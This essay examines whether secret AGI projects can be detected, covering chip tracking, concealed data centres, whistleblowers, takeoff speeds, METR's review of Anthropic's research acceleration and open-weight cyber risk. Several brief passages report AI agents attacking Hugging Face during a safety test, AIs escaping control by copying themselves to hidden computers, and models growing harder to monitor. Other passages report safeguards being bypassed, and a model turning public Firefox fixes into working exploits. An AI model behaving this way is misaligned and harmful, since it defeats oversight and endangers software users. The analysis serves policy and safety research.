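The assumed speed is about half of an H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic. The assumed power lies between two published estimates for 100,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates 130 MW, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates 150 MW. The calculation also assumes that chips never break down or wait for each other, so real training would take longer.

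Somebody with 64 chips therefore cannot train a frontier model from scratch, but they could download an open-weight model that is only months behind the best closed ones. Running or modifying a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training it. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations, which the 64 chips could reach in 18 days. The treaty would also require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellite images reliably reveal.

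Small clusters are also enough for a good deal of research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to push the frontier will eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

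Hibbard was therefore right about training the most capable models, but Goertzel and Pitt were closer to the truth about almost everything else. The hedge-fund programmer they imagined would be as hard to detect today as in 2012.

### Disguising a large site

A government might try to hide 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state could probably power the chips without the public grid.

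Teague and colleagues considered whether a state could put the chips on the seabed, where cold water would carry away the heat. Supplying electricity would be fairly easy, because existing undersea cables carry far more than 150 MW. Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by unplugging a connector and plugging it back in, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A rich state could still install many spare parts and accept long delays.

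Heat sensors would probably not detect a finished underwater site unless it lay in shallow, calm water. Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting it during construction, because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cable. Teague and colleagues concluded that a secretive state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

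Koopmanschap and Barten agree that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also say researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough to be confident about it.

A project could instead divide its chips among many places. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would together match the top row of the table, and each would look like a supermarket. Training this way is slower because the chips have to exchange results over long distances, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that developers are getting better at it. The paper expects satellite pictures, suppliers' records and inspections to struggle to detect this kind of training, as well as training at single sites with very good security.

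Better chips will also make hiding easier. According to Scher and Thiergart, chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues for five years, the 140 MW site in the table will need about 13 MW to do the same work in the same time, which is close to the power of the smallest site that satellites reliably reveal.

Computing power at the frontier, however, is growing. The largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. Hibbard's argument therefore works for a secret project that has to keep up with the leading companies, since it would need an ever larger site. The argument gets steadily weaker for a project that only has to reach some fixed, dangerous level of ability, because the site it would need gets smaller every year.

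### Following the chips

Tracking chips from the factory may be easier than finding them afterwards. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Nobody can secretly make a leading AI chip at home, the way a programmer can write an algorithm. Goertzel and Pitt did not consider tracking chips from the factory.

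Sales records already account for most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it would be enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

Chips can drop out of the records through smuggling. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

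Trade statistics provide another clue. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this mismatch as consistent with large-scale smuggling.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how hard it can be to check even one known customer. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, at the American government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and found "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December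 2026 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Investigators do better when they combine several kinds of evidence. For example, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 MW of data-centre capacity, a large share of the few hundred megawatts in all of Thailand. Grunewald notes that most of the suspected cases involve a little-known company ordering far more chips than it has any clear use for. Sales staff could notice such orders without satellite imagery.

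Nvidia plans to make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). Tracking will not necessarily show what a customer does with the chips. Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. A secret AGI project could likewise rent chips in a publicly known data centre, so it would have no building of its own to hide.

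### Following the people

Researchers are the other scarce ingredient. Scher, who works for MIRI, thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people in the world could help advance the frontier, few enough for investigators to watch. His paper lists 28 ways to check whether people are doing forbidden research.

He ranks whistleblowers first among ways to detect secret projects. He suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower from a hostile country might also need asylum for the whole family. The laws now protecting AI company employees offer neither payment nor asylum, and they would be little help to someone working for a secret military programme.

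Scher's other methods include spying, interviews with scientists, search warrants and sting operations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can have inspectors sent to any site in another member country at short notice, and that country may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, so it is weak evidence that such inspections would work for AI. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only substantial physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

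The list also includes lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Both are surveillance in Mann's sense, meaning watching from above, so anyone who wanted to catch rogue projects by watching the powerful from below would also have to accept a good deal of surveillance.

As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a project, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. AI systems that do research are also easy to copy and hard to find, especially if they run on ordinary computers. Scher thinks inspectors will have one advantage, because people will object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human beings.

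Hibbard suggested that AI would be good at detecting secret AIs, and it already helps to find buildings. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search permit databases, and Clymer's program scans satellite images. Recognising a secret AI by its behaviour is harder. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, quotes a security engineer on years of attempts to flag abnormal behaviour on computers automatically: "we never really succeeded at that". Another interviewee recommended watching internet traffic to the companies that run AI models for customers. This could expose an agent that depends on a rented model, but a project running a downloaded model on its own chips would send no such traffic.

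### Inside a company everybody knows about

A rogue project might also be an undisclosed model inside a well-known company. Satellite images would not reveal this. Epoch AI often cannot find out which company is using a data centre, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are secret. Even when the user is known, one site can run many jobs at once, and training a dangerous model looks the same from above as running a chatbot for the public.

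Goertzel and Pitt's point about the lack of a border between narrow AI and AGI applies here too. Legislators have avoided the problem by counting computing operations, which a company can measure without deciding whether its model is an AGI. But outsiders cannot count the operations themselves, so they have to rely on the company's figures or on an inspector with access to its computers.

The most capable model may exist for months before the public hears of it, because no American law requires a company to announce a model it uses only internally.

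Waiting for release is a problem because models can do harm before then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test. Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines many leading models before release, wrote that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out what AISI wants companies to do about this.

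Outside evaluators can see much more than satellites can, but they depend on the company for access and time. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some evaluators said they were getting far less time to study models before release. Evaluators who arrive only for the last few days of testing are also too late to see what a model did during development.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are becoming harder to monitor, based on AISI's tests of models before release. This limits what the company can see and what it can show others. Hibbard wanted the public to know what was going on inside AI projects, and he assumed that the people running them already knew.

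## Can public scrutiny act before a fast takeoff is over?

Finding a dangerous AGI project helps only if people still have time to do something about it. Somebody has to notice the problem, tell others who can judge it, choose a response and carry it out. Call T the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can correct the project any longer. Scrutiny can work only if:

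time to notice + time to disclose + time to decide + time to act < T

A project would be beyond public control if, say, its AI had copied itself to computers that nobody could find, or its owners had become too powerful for any government to stop. Only the total delay between a dangerous development and the response to it matters, so publishing test results every hour would achieve little if the legislature then took a year to act.

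A slow takeoff would leave enough time for elections and new laws, but a fast one might leave only days or hours.

### How old the public's information is

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assessed the models that the company had on 15 July. METR published its review of the section on automated research 113 days later, on 5 November, and the public learned of its doubts about the early-warning threshold only then. The previous round was also slow. On 8 May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration at an early stage, which METR then found that autumn.

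Incident reports should arrive sooner, since the laws set deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days. But a company cannot report what it has not noticed, and OpenAI was slow to learn of the Hugging Face attack. Deciding what to do takes even longer. More than a year passed between Governor Newsom's veto of California's first frontier AI bill and its much milder successor taking effect.

How much these delays matter depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose capability, measured, for example, by the length of the tasks a system can complete, doubles at a steady rate. The number of doublings a reader has missed is the age of the report divided by the doubling time. If capability doubles every 90 days, the reader of a 90-day-old report has missed one doubling, and the current system is twice as capable as the one described. If capability doubles every two weeks, the reader has missed 90 ÷ 14 ≈ 6.4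 doublings, and the current system is about 86 times as capable. The table shows the same calculation for other delays.

| Age of the report | Capability doubles every year | Every 90 days | Every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.01 times as capable | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
| 15 days | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 90 days | 1.2 times | 2 times | 86 times |
| 113 days | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 270 times |

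A review that takes 113 days is a fair guide to current capability if capability doubles every year, but nearly worthless if it doubles every two weeks. A three-day-old report is useful at either speed.

### Why Hibbard expected years

Hibbard argued in 2008 that AI would improve gradually until it reached human level. The public would get to know weaker systems first, as voice interfaces and household robots, and a serious political debate would follow. Even after that, he thought the explosive stage might be "years or even decades" away, because any brain, even a better one, has to spend time learning from the world before it can behave intelligently.

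In his 2016 reply to Scott Alexander, Hibbard argued on more technical grounds that the huge computing needs that would expose a secret project would also slow a takeoff. He expected the winners of the race to already be using a great deal of hardware fairly efficiently, so neither adding computers nor reducing waste could cause an intelligence explosion. He also thought an AI's knowledge could not grow explosively, since gaining knowledge requires interaction with the world.

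Hibbard also pointed to mammal brains. Their volumes vary by a factor of about 10,000, yet their network diameter, roughly the number of connections a signal must cross to get from one neuron to another, stays at about 2.6. Each neuron in a larger brain needs more connections to keep the diameter that low. Hibbard gave no formula, but a simple model can estimate how many more. If each neuron connects to k others at random, a signal can reach about k^2.6 neurons in 2.6 steps. A brain with ten times as many neurons therefore needs about 2.4 times as many connections per neuron, and 24 times as many connections in all.

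This would make growth expensive but wouldn't stop it. An AI also doesn't have to copy the wiring of a brain, and it could become more dangerous without becoming larger, since its owner could run it faster, train it better or make more copies.

Hibbard accepted that an AI could drive its own growth. He thought more intelligence would earn more money, which would buy more intelligence, so a few large AIs would pull ahead of the rest. But this process depends on sales and purchases, which take time and which outsiders can often see.

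### Goertzel and Pitt's advice to slow down

Goertzel and Pitt were less sure about the pace. They wrote in 2012 that nobody had tried this kind of self-improvement, so it might run into unknown bottlenecks or find unknown ways to speed up. They regarded comparisons with nuclear chain reactions as more poetic than scientific. Since they could not forecast T, they proposed that developers lengthen it by giving an AGI a strong motivation to consult people and other AGIs whenever it changes itself. The early stages of self-improvement would then happen slowly and with others involved. They noted that this is almost the opposite of AI boxing, which confines an AI and limits its contact with the outside world.

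They also advised building AGI sooner, arguing that the same ideas would produce slower progress on 2012 computers than on 2022 computers. This is a sensible way to avoid a sudden jump, but it brings the danger closer, and it works only if the early builders don't also speed up the hardware. The advice to consult people is hard to follow in a race, because a project that pauses to do so may lose to one that doesn't.

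Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a society of AGIs with similar ethics would correct any member that went astray. But they admitted that the others would be powerless to respond if one member's ethics changed during a hard takeoff. They added that a single AGI might have trouble seizing the resources of many similar ones, which could give the rest time to react. David Brin's plan for rival AIs to police each other is also vulnerable to a hard takeoff, because it works only if the rivals stay roughly equal.

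### Yudkowsky's case for speed

In 2010, Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued that an AI might find plenty of spare hardware already available and that human intelligence is probably far from the upper limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the central quantity in the dispute as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

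He took the comparison with a chain reaction more seriously than Goertzel and Pitt did. Physicists describe a reactor by k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. To use invented numbers, if each improvement to an AI made possible another one 0.8 times as large, all the improvements together would add up to only five times the first. If each were instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the improvement after twenty rounds would be 38 times as large as the first, and the process would still be speeding up.

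Yudkowsky looked for evidence about the returns in human evolution, the progress of chess programs and Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. Evolution got from ape-like ancestors to humans without any sign that each gain in intelligence was drastically harder than the last. Moore's law shows why he expected AI to be different from earlier technology. Human engineers kept it going while thinking at a constant speed. If they had been programs running on their own chips, each doubling might have halved the time to the next one. The doublings would then take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the total would never exceed three years.

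No real process could complete that series, and Yudkowsky did not claim to know the true returns. He proposed that each side write down its assumptions as a curve and check the curve against history.

Recent AI history has supported Hibbard's predictions that the public would meet weaker systems first and that politicians would start to argue about them. His view of learning has held up less well, because language models acquired much of their knowledge from text that people had already written, and every copy of a trained model starts with that knowledge. Yudkowsky's point about spare hardware is also weaker now, because training a leading model has turned out to need enormous numbers of chips. A small team is therefore less likely to reach superintelligence suddenly on idle computers than it seemed in 2010.

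That leaves the returns on reinvestment, which nobody could measure until AI was doing a good deal of AI research. Faster progress doesn't prove that the loop has started, because people can cause it too. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, but the cause appeared to be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

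### Progress at Anthropic in 2026

The best evidence about the loop comes from METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the METR staff did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

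METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life".

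The estimate is less reliable because the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and the best models are close to full marks on many of them. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's older scores understated its models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Still, at METR's central estimate, the 113 days between 15 July and its verdict covered about as much progress as seven months at the earlier pace.

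The redactions that METR disclosed make it hard for outsiders to check the timing condition. They cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models, which anyone estimating T would need more than anything else in the document. But publishing this material could also shorten T for everybody if a rival used it to speed up.

Outsiders would also have had trouble noticing the acceleration themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. The time to notice, which is the first term of the condition, can therefore include the months before a release.

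### From a doubling to a takeoff

A company that improves its models twice as fast as before is not yet in a fast takeoff, but the worry is that better models will speed up the work on the next ones. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much help Anthropic's researchers must already be getting from AI, without having seen the redacted evidence.

1. *Software has to speed up more than total progress does.* Capability comes from better methods as well as more computing power. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress, which was roughly what the researcher Tom Davidson guessed about recent years in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because (3 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. Cotra allowed a range of two to three times.
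2. *Labour has to speed up more than software does.* Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software research grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. *New ideas get harder to find.* Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra put the current figure at about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

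Cotra wrote that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would be a fast takeoff, or close to one, and the reviews METR published this year would have been too slow for it.

Other evidence of speed is harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. He concluded, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double her output. A reader replying to Kwa suggested that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

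OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts at monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

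These percentages may understate how suddenly full automation could arrive. Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with the same chance of success, and nobody steps in when one fails. At March's 23 percent, an agent finishes the project about once in 1,500 attempts. At October's 46 percent, it finishes about once in 50. At 90 percent, it would finish more often than not. Somebody watching only for completed projects would see almost none for a long time and then a rapid increase. Real projects are less likely to fail this way, since people can check the work and ask the agent to try again, which is roughly what researchers do now.

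### The case for bottlenecks

The best argument for a gradual takeoff is an updated version of Hibbard's. An AI working to improve AI has to learn from experiments, which take time and use scarce computers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading companies to imagine replacing each employee with thirty digital copies that think thirty times as fast as a person, which would multiply the company's mental labour by 900. The researchers thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably still limit progress.

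*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the text of Davidson's talk, lists two more obstacles: researchers find fewer new ideas for the same effort, and companies have to retrain models from scratch to use many of them. Hardware limits how fast companies can retrain. A site with 100,000 chips needs about 12 days for a training run at the threshold in the American laws, and the leading companies' runs can be larger. If capability doubled every two weeks, most of the gains would have to come from adjusting existing models or giving them better tools.

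METR's result can also support this side. If Cotra is right, about ten times as much labour has produced only twice as much progress, so something other than labour is already in short supply. OpenAI made a similar point in its earlier *Research acceleration* post (September 2026). It expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because research has "many potential bottlenecks", and said that people still set the priorities. The agents are also expensive, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day.

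But progress could still be fast despite a bottleneck. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of software research rises with the square root of labour, so 900 times as much labour would make it 30 times as fast. If computing power kept growing normally and still supplied half of normal progress, total progress would be (30 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 15 times its normal pace. A year's progress would then take about 24 days, and almost five years' worth would happen during a 113-day review. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and it assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed doubted that it could do so to any great extent.

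The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far clever planning can replace experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which would put Yudkowsky's k above 1. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues contrast observers who expect full automation with others who regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software. METR's findings make the second view hard to hold about Anthropic, though a doubled pace with people still in charge is far from a takeoff that lasts weeks.

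### What speed each kind of transparency could survive

The table applies the timing condition to the main kinds of transparency, assuming the takeoff begins without warning. The judgements in the last column are rough.

| Kind of transparency | Delay | Fastest takeoff in which it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Public debate that leads to a new law | A year or more | Several years |
| Risk report with an outside review | Three or four months, plus time to decide | A year or two |
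| Incident report to a government | 1 to 15 days after the company notices, plus time to decide | Several months, if officials can act at once |
| Warning from an employee | Days, if somebody with power listens | Weeks or months |
| Evaluators inside the company who see results as they arrive | Hours or days | Weeks, if they can stop the work |
| Limits that the company publishes before training and must obey | Almost none, once a test shows that the AI has crossed one | Perhaps days |

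Most current arrangements belong in the upper half of the table. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published a week after they left, which is fast for an outside review, but they had no power to stop anything. The table omits open-source release because its delay varies. Critics can examine a project's code almost immediately if the project publishes it as it is written, but a company that trains a model in private and then releases the weights gives them nothing to examine until it has finished.

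Nothing in the table would help against a takeoff that lasted only hours. Outsiders would have to act beforehand, which is a reason to do more of the scrutiny before a training run than after it. Satellite analysts can watch a data centre for months during construction. A company that publishes its safety case before training begins gives its critics time to object, however fast the model improves later.

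Early scrutiny depends on people foreseeing what a model will do. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration this year, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If a jump in a model's ability surprises even its developers, nothing they published before the training run will have warned anyone about it.

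## Does openness spread dangerous techniques faster than it exposes them?

A developer who publishes plans before a training run gives critics more time to object and imitators more time to copy. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether other people can copy what the developer releases faster than somebody can find its flaws and get the fixes to everyone who runs it. If so, careless and malicious people will be using the technique before anyone understands what is wrong with it. Otherwise, most people will end up using a corrected version.

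### Copying and repair

The two speeds differ a great deal between the kinds of thing a developer can release.

If a company publishes a safety result, such as its model helping testers plan a cyberattack in 12 of 100 attempts, rivals learn that the ability is within reach but get almost nothing they can copy. Outside experts may spot a badly designed test within days, and only the company has to make corrections, because nobody else runs the model.

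Copying a better training method usually takes months because it requires engineers and a lot of computing power. Bostrom noted that this effort gives the originator a short monopoly even when anyone may copy the idea. But the surest way to check a training method is to train a model with it, so the people who check it most thoroughly also learn to use it.

Open model weights can be downloaded much faster than their flaws can be found. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is in the three-trillion-parameter class (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte per parameter, that is three terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in under seven hours. If flaws are found later, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one.

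Linus's law also works less well for weights than for ordinary software. The likely victim of a security hole in Firefox is the person using it, so she wants the update. Someone who downloads a model to help with a cyberattack benefits from weak safeguards and will keep the old version, so the fix never reaches the users whose misuse it is meant to prevent.

### How long private weights delay copying

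Keeping weights private delays copying but doesn't prevent it, because other developers train similar models and release them. The delay lasts roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones, which Epoch AI puts at four months on average this year.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag grew to 93 days. Earlier flagship releases started 71 to 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, started 175 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private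 models, so the lag is probably longer when counted from the day a company first has the ability.

For hacking, the lag is a little longer but has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testing centre, CAISI, similarly found that an open model from June matched the hacking ability of a closed model from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the newer GLM-5.3 on a different set of tests and found a longer lag of six to seven months.

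When a closed company finds that its model can do something dangerous, it has perhaps three to seven months before anyone can download a model that can do the same. Models that run on consumer hardware take somewhat longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they matched the frontier within a year or less.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking lessons

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger of releasing its model's weights. Maier explains that the company had seen the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

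The company then tested the effect. It gave the model the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the finished program, and asked it to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
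| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security lessons doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of its gains since K3. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs probably has most of the skills needed to exploit them, so removing those lessons has a limited effect. The test is also Moonshot's own, and Maier notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models.

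Moonshot's rule is that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a sensible limit for one company to set, but it lets the closed companies decide the pace, because the limit rises whenever one of them releases a model that is better at hacking.

### Who can use what is public?

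Goertzel and Pitt's reassurance that terrorists seldom master cutting-edge technology was always less comforting about hacking, since plenty of criminals are good programmers.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on how much skill a hacker needs to attack Firefox. The researchers played an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing each time.

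The $1,000 does not include the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, and similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after they had spent about as much. A novice would struggle to do that preparation, but someone only has to do it once and can then share or sell the result. I think the sociological protection is still real, but it now depends on criminals not knowing even one competent person who would help them.

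Safeguards in the model did not help. Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise and met no refusals from any provider. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a commercial reason to make this comparison, but Epoch AI's experience suggests the same.

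These experiments measure what attackers could do, which is easier than measuring what they have done. A company that serves a closed model can search its transcripts for abuse, as Anthropic did, but people who run a downloaded model leave no such record. Investigators who find malicious software usually cannot tell which model helped write it. Low counts of misuse of open models would therefore be weak evidence that the models are safe.

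### Many eyes and few hands

Software security is the best available test of whether openness exposes flaws faster than it spreads them, because programmers have debated this question for decades and AI has greatly increased the capacity to inspect code.

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) records that on 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, but withheld it from general sale. Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is more than 60 a day, even spread over the whole five months before GLM-5.3 gave everybody similar abilities.

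Flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. The number of recorded vulnerabilities has surged this year, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But of the flaws that Anthropic's models found and reported, VulnCheck found only a small fraction marked as fixed. Some of the rest are recent reports that maintainers have not had time to deal with, and others may turn out to be trivial. Still, many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have no more time for repairs when an AI sends them a hundred reports overnight.

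VulnCheck also finds that attackers have continued to exploit a roughly steady share of recorded flaws. This counts against the fear that publishing flaws mostly helps criminals, since easier attacks might have raised that share. But the total number of recorded flaws has grown a lot, so attackers are still exploiting more of them than before.

In the Firefox case the two speeds are easy to compare:

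time exposed = wait for the update − time to build the attack

Firefox now ships updates every week. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to find an attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. If Mozilla published a fix six days before the next update, users would therefore be exposed for between four and five and a half days. If updates went out every two days, the exposure would be at most a day and a half. Ament and colleagues recommend faster updates, and also that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out. An open project would then need only a small amount of secrecy, which would end when the fix reached users.

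The experiment also supports the case for openness. Its attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in the update of 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. People outside any vetted programme made Firefox safer by using a model that was also available to criminals.

But AI models are harder to repair than browsers. A programmer can find the faulty line in Firefox and change it, whereas a model's faults are spread across its weights. Outsiders also often can't fully inspect how a model was produced, even when they can copy it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

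### Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide what to do with a possibly dangerous discovery by an unreleased Claude model, a new attack on lattice cryptography. This family of codes is meant to withstand future quantum computers, and two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it.

According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), Anthropic sent drafts of its quantum research papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment the same day.

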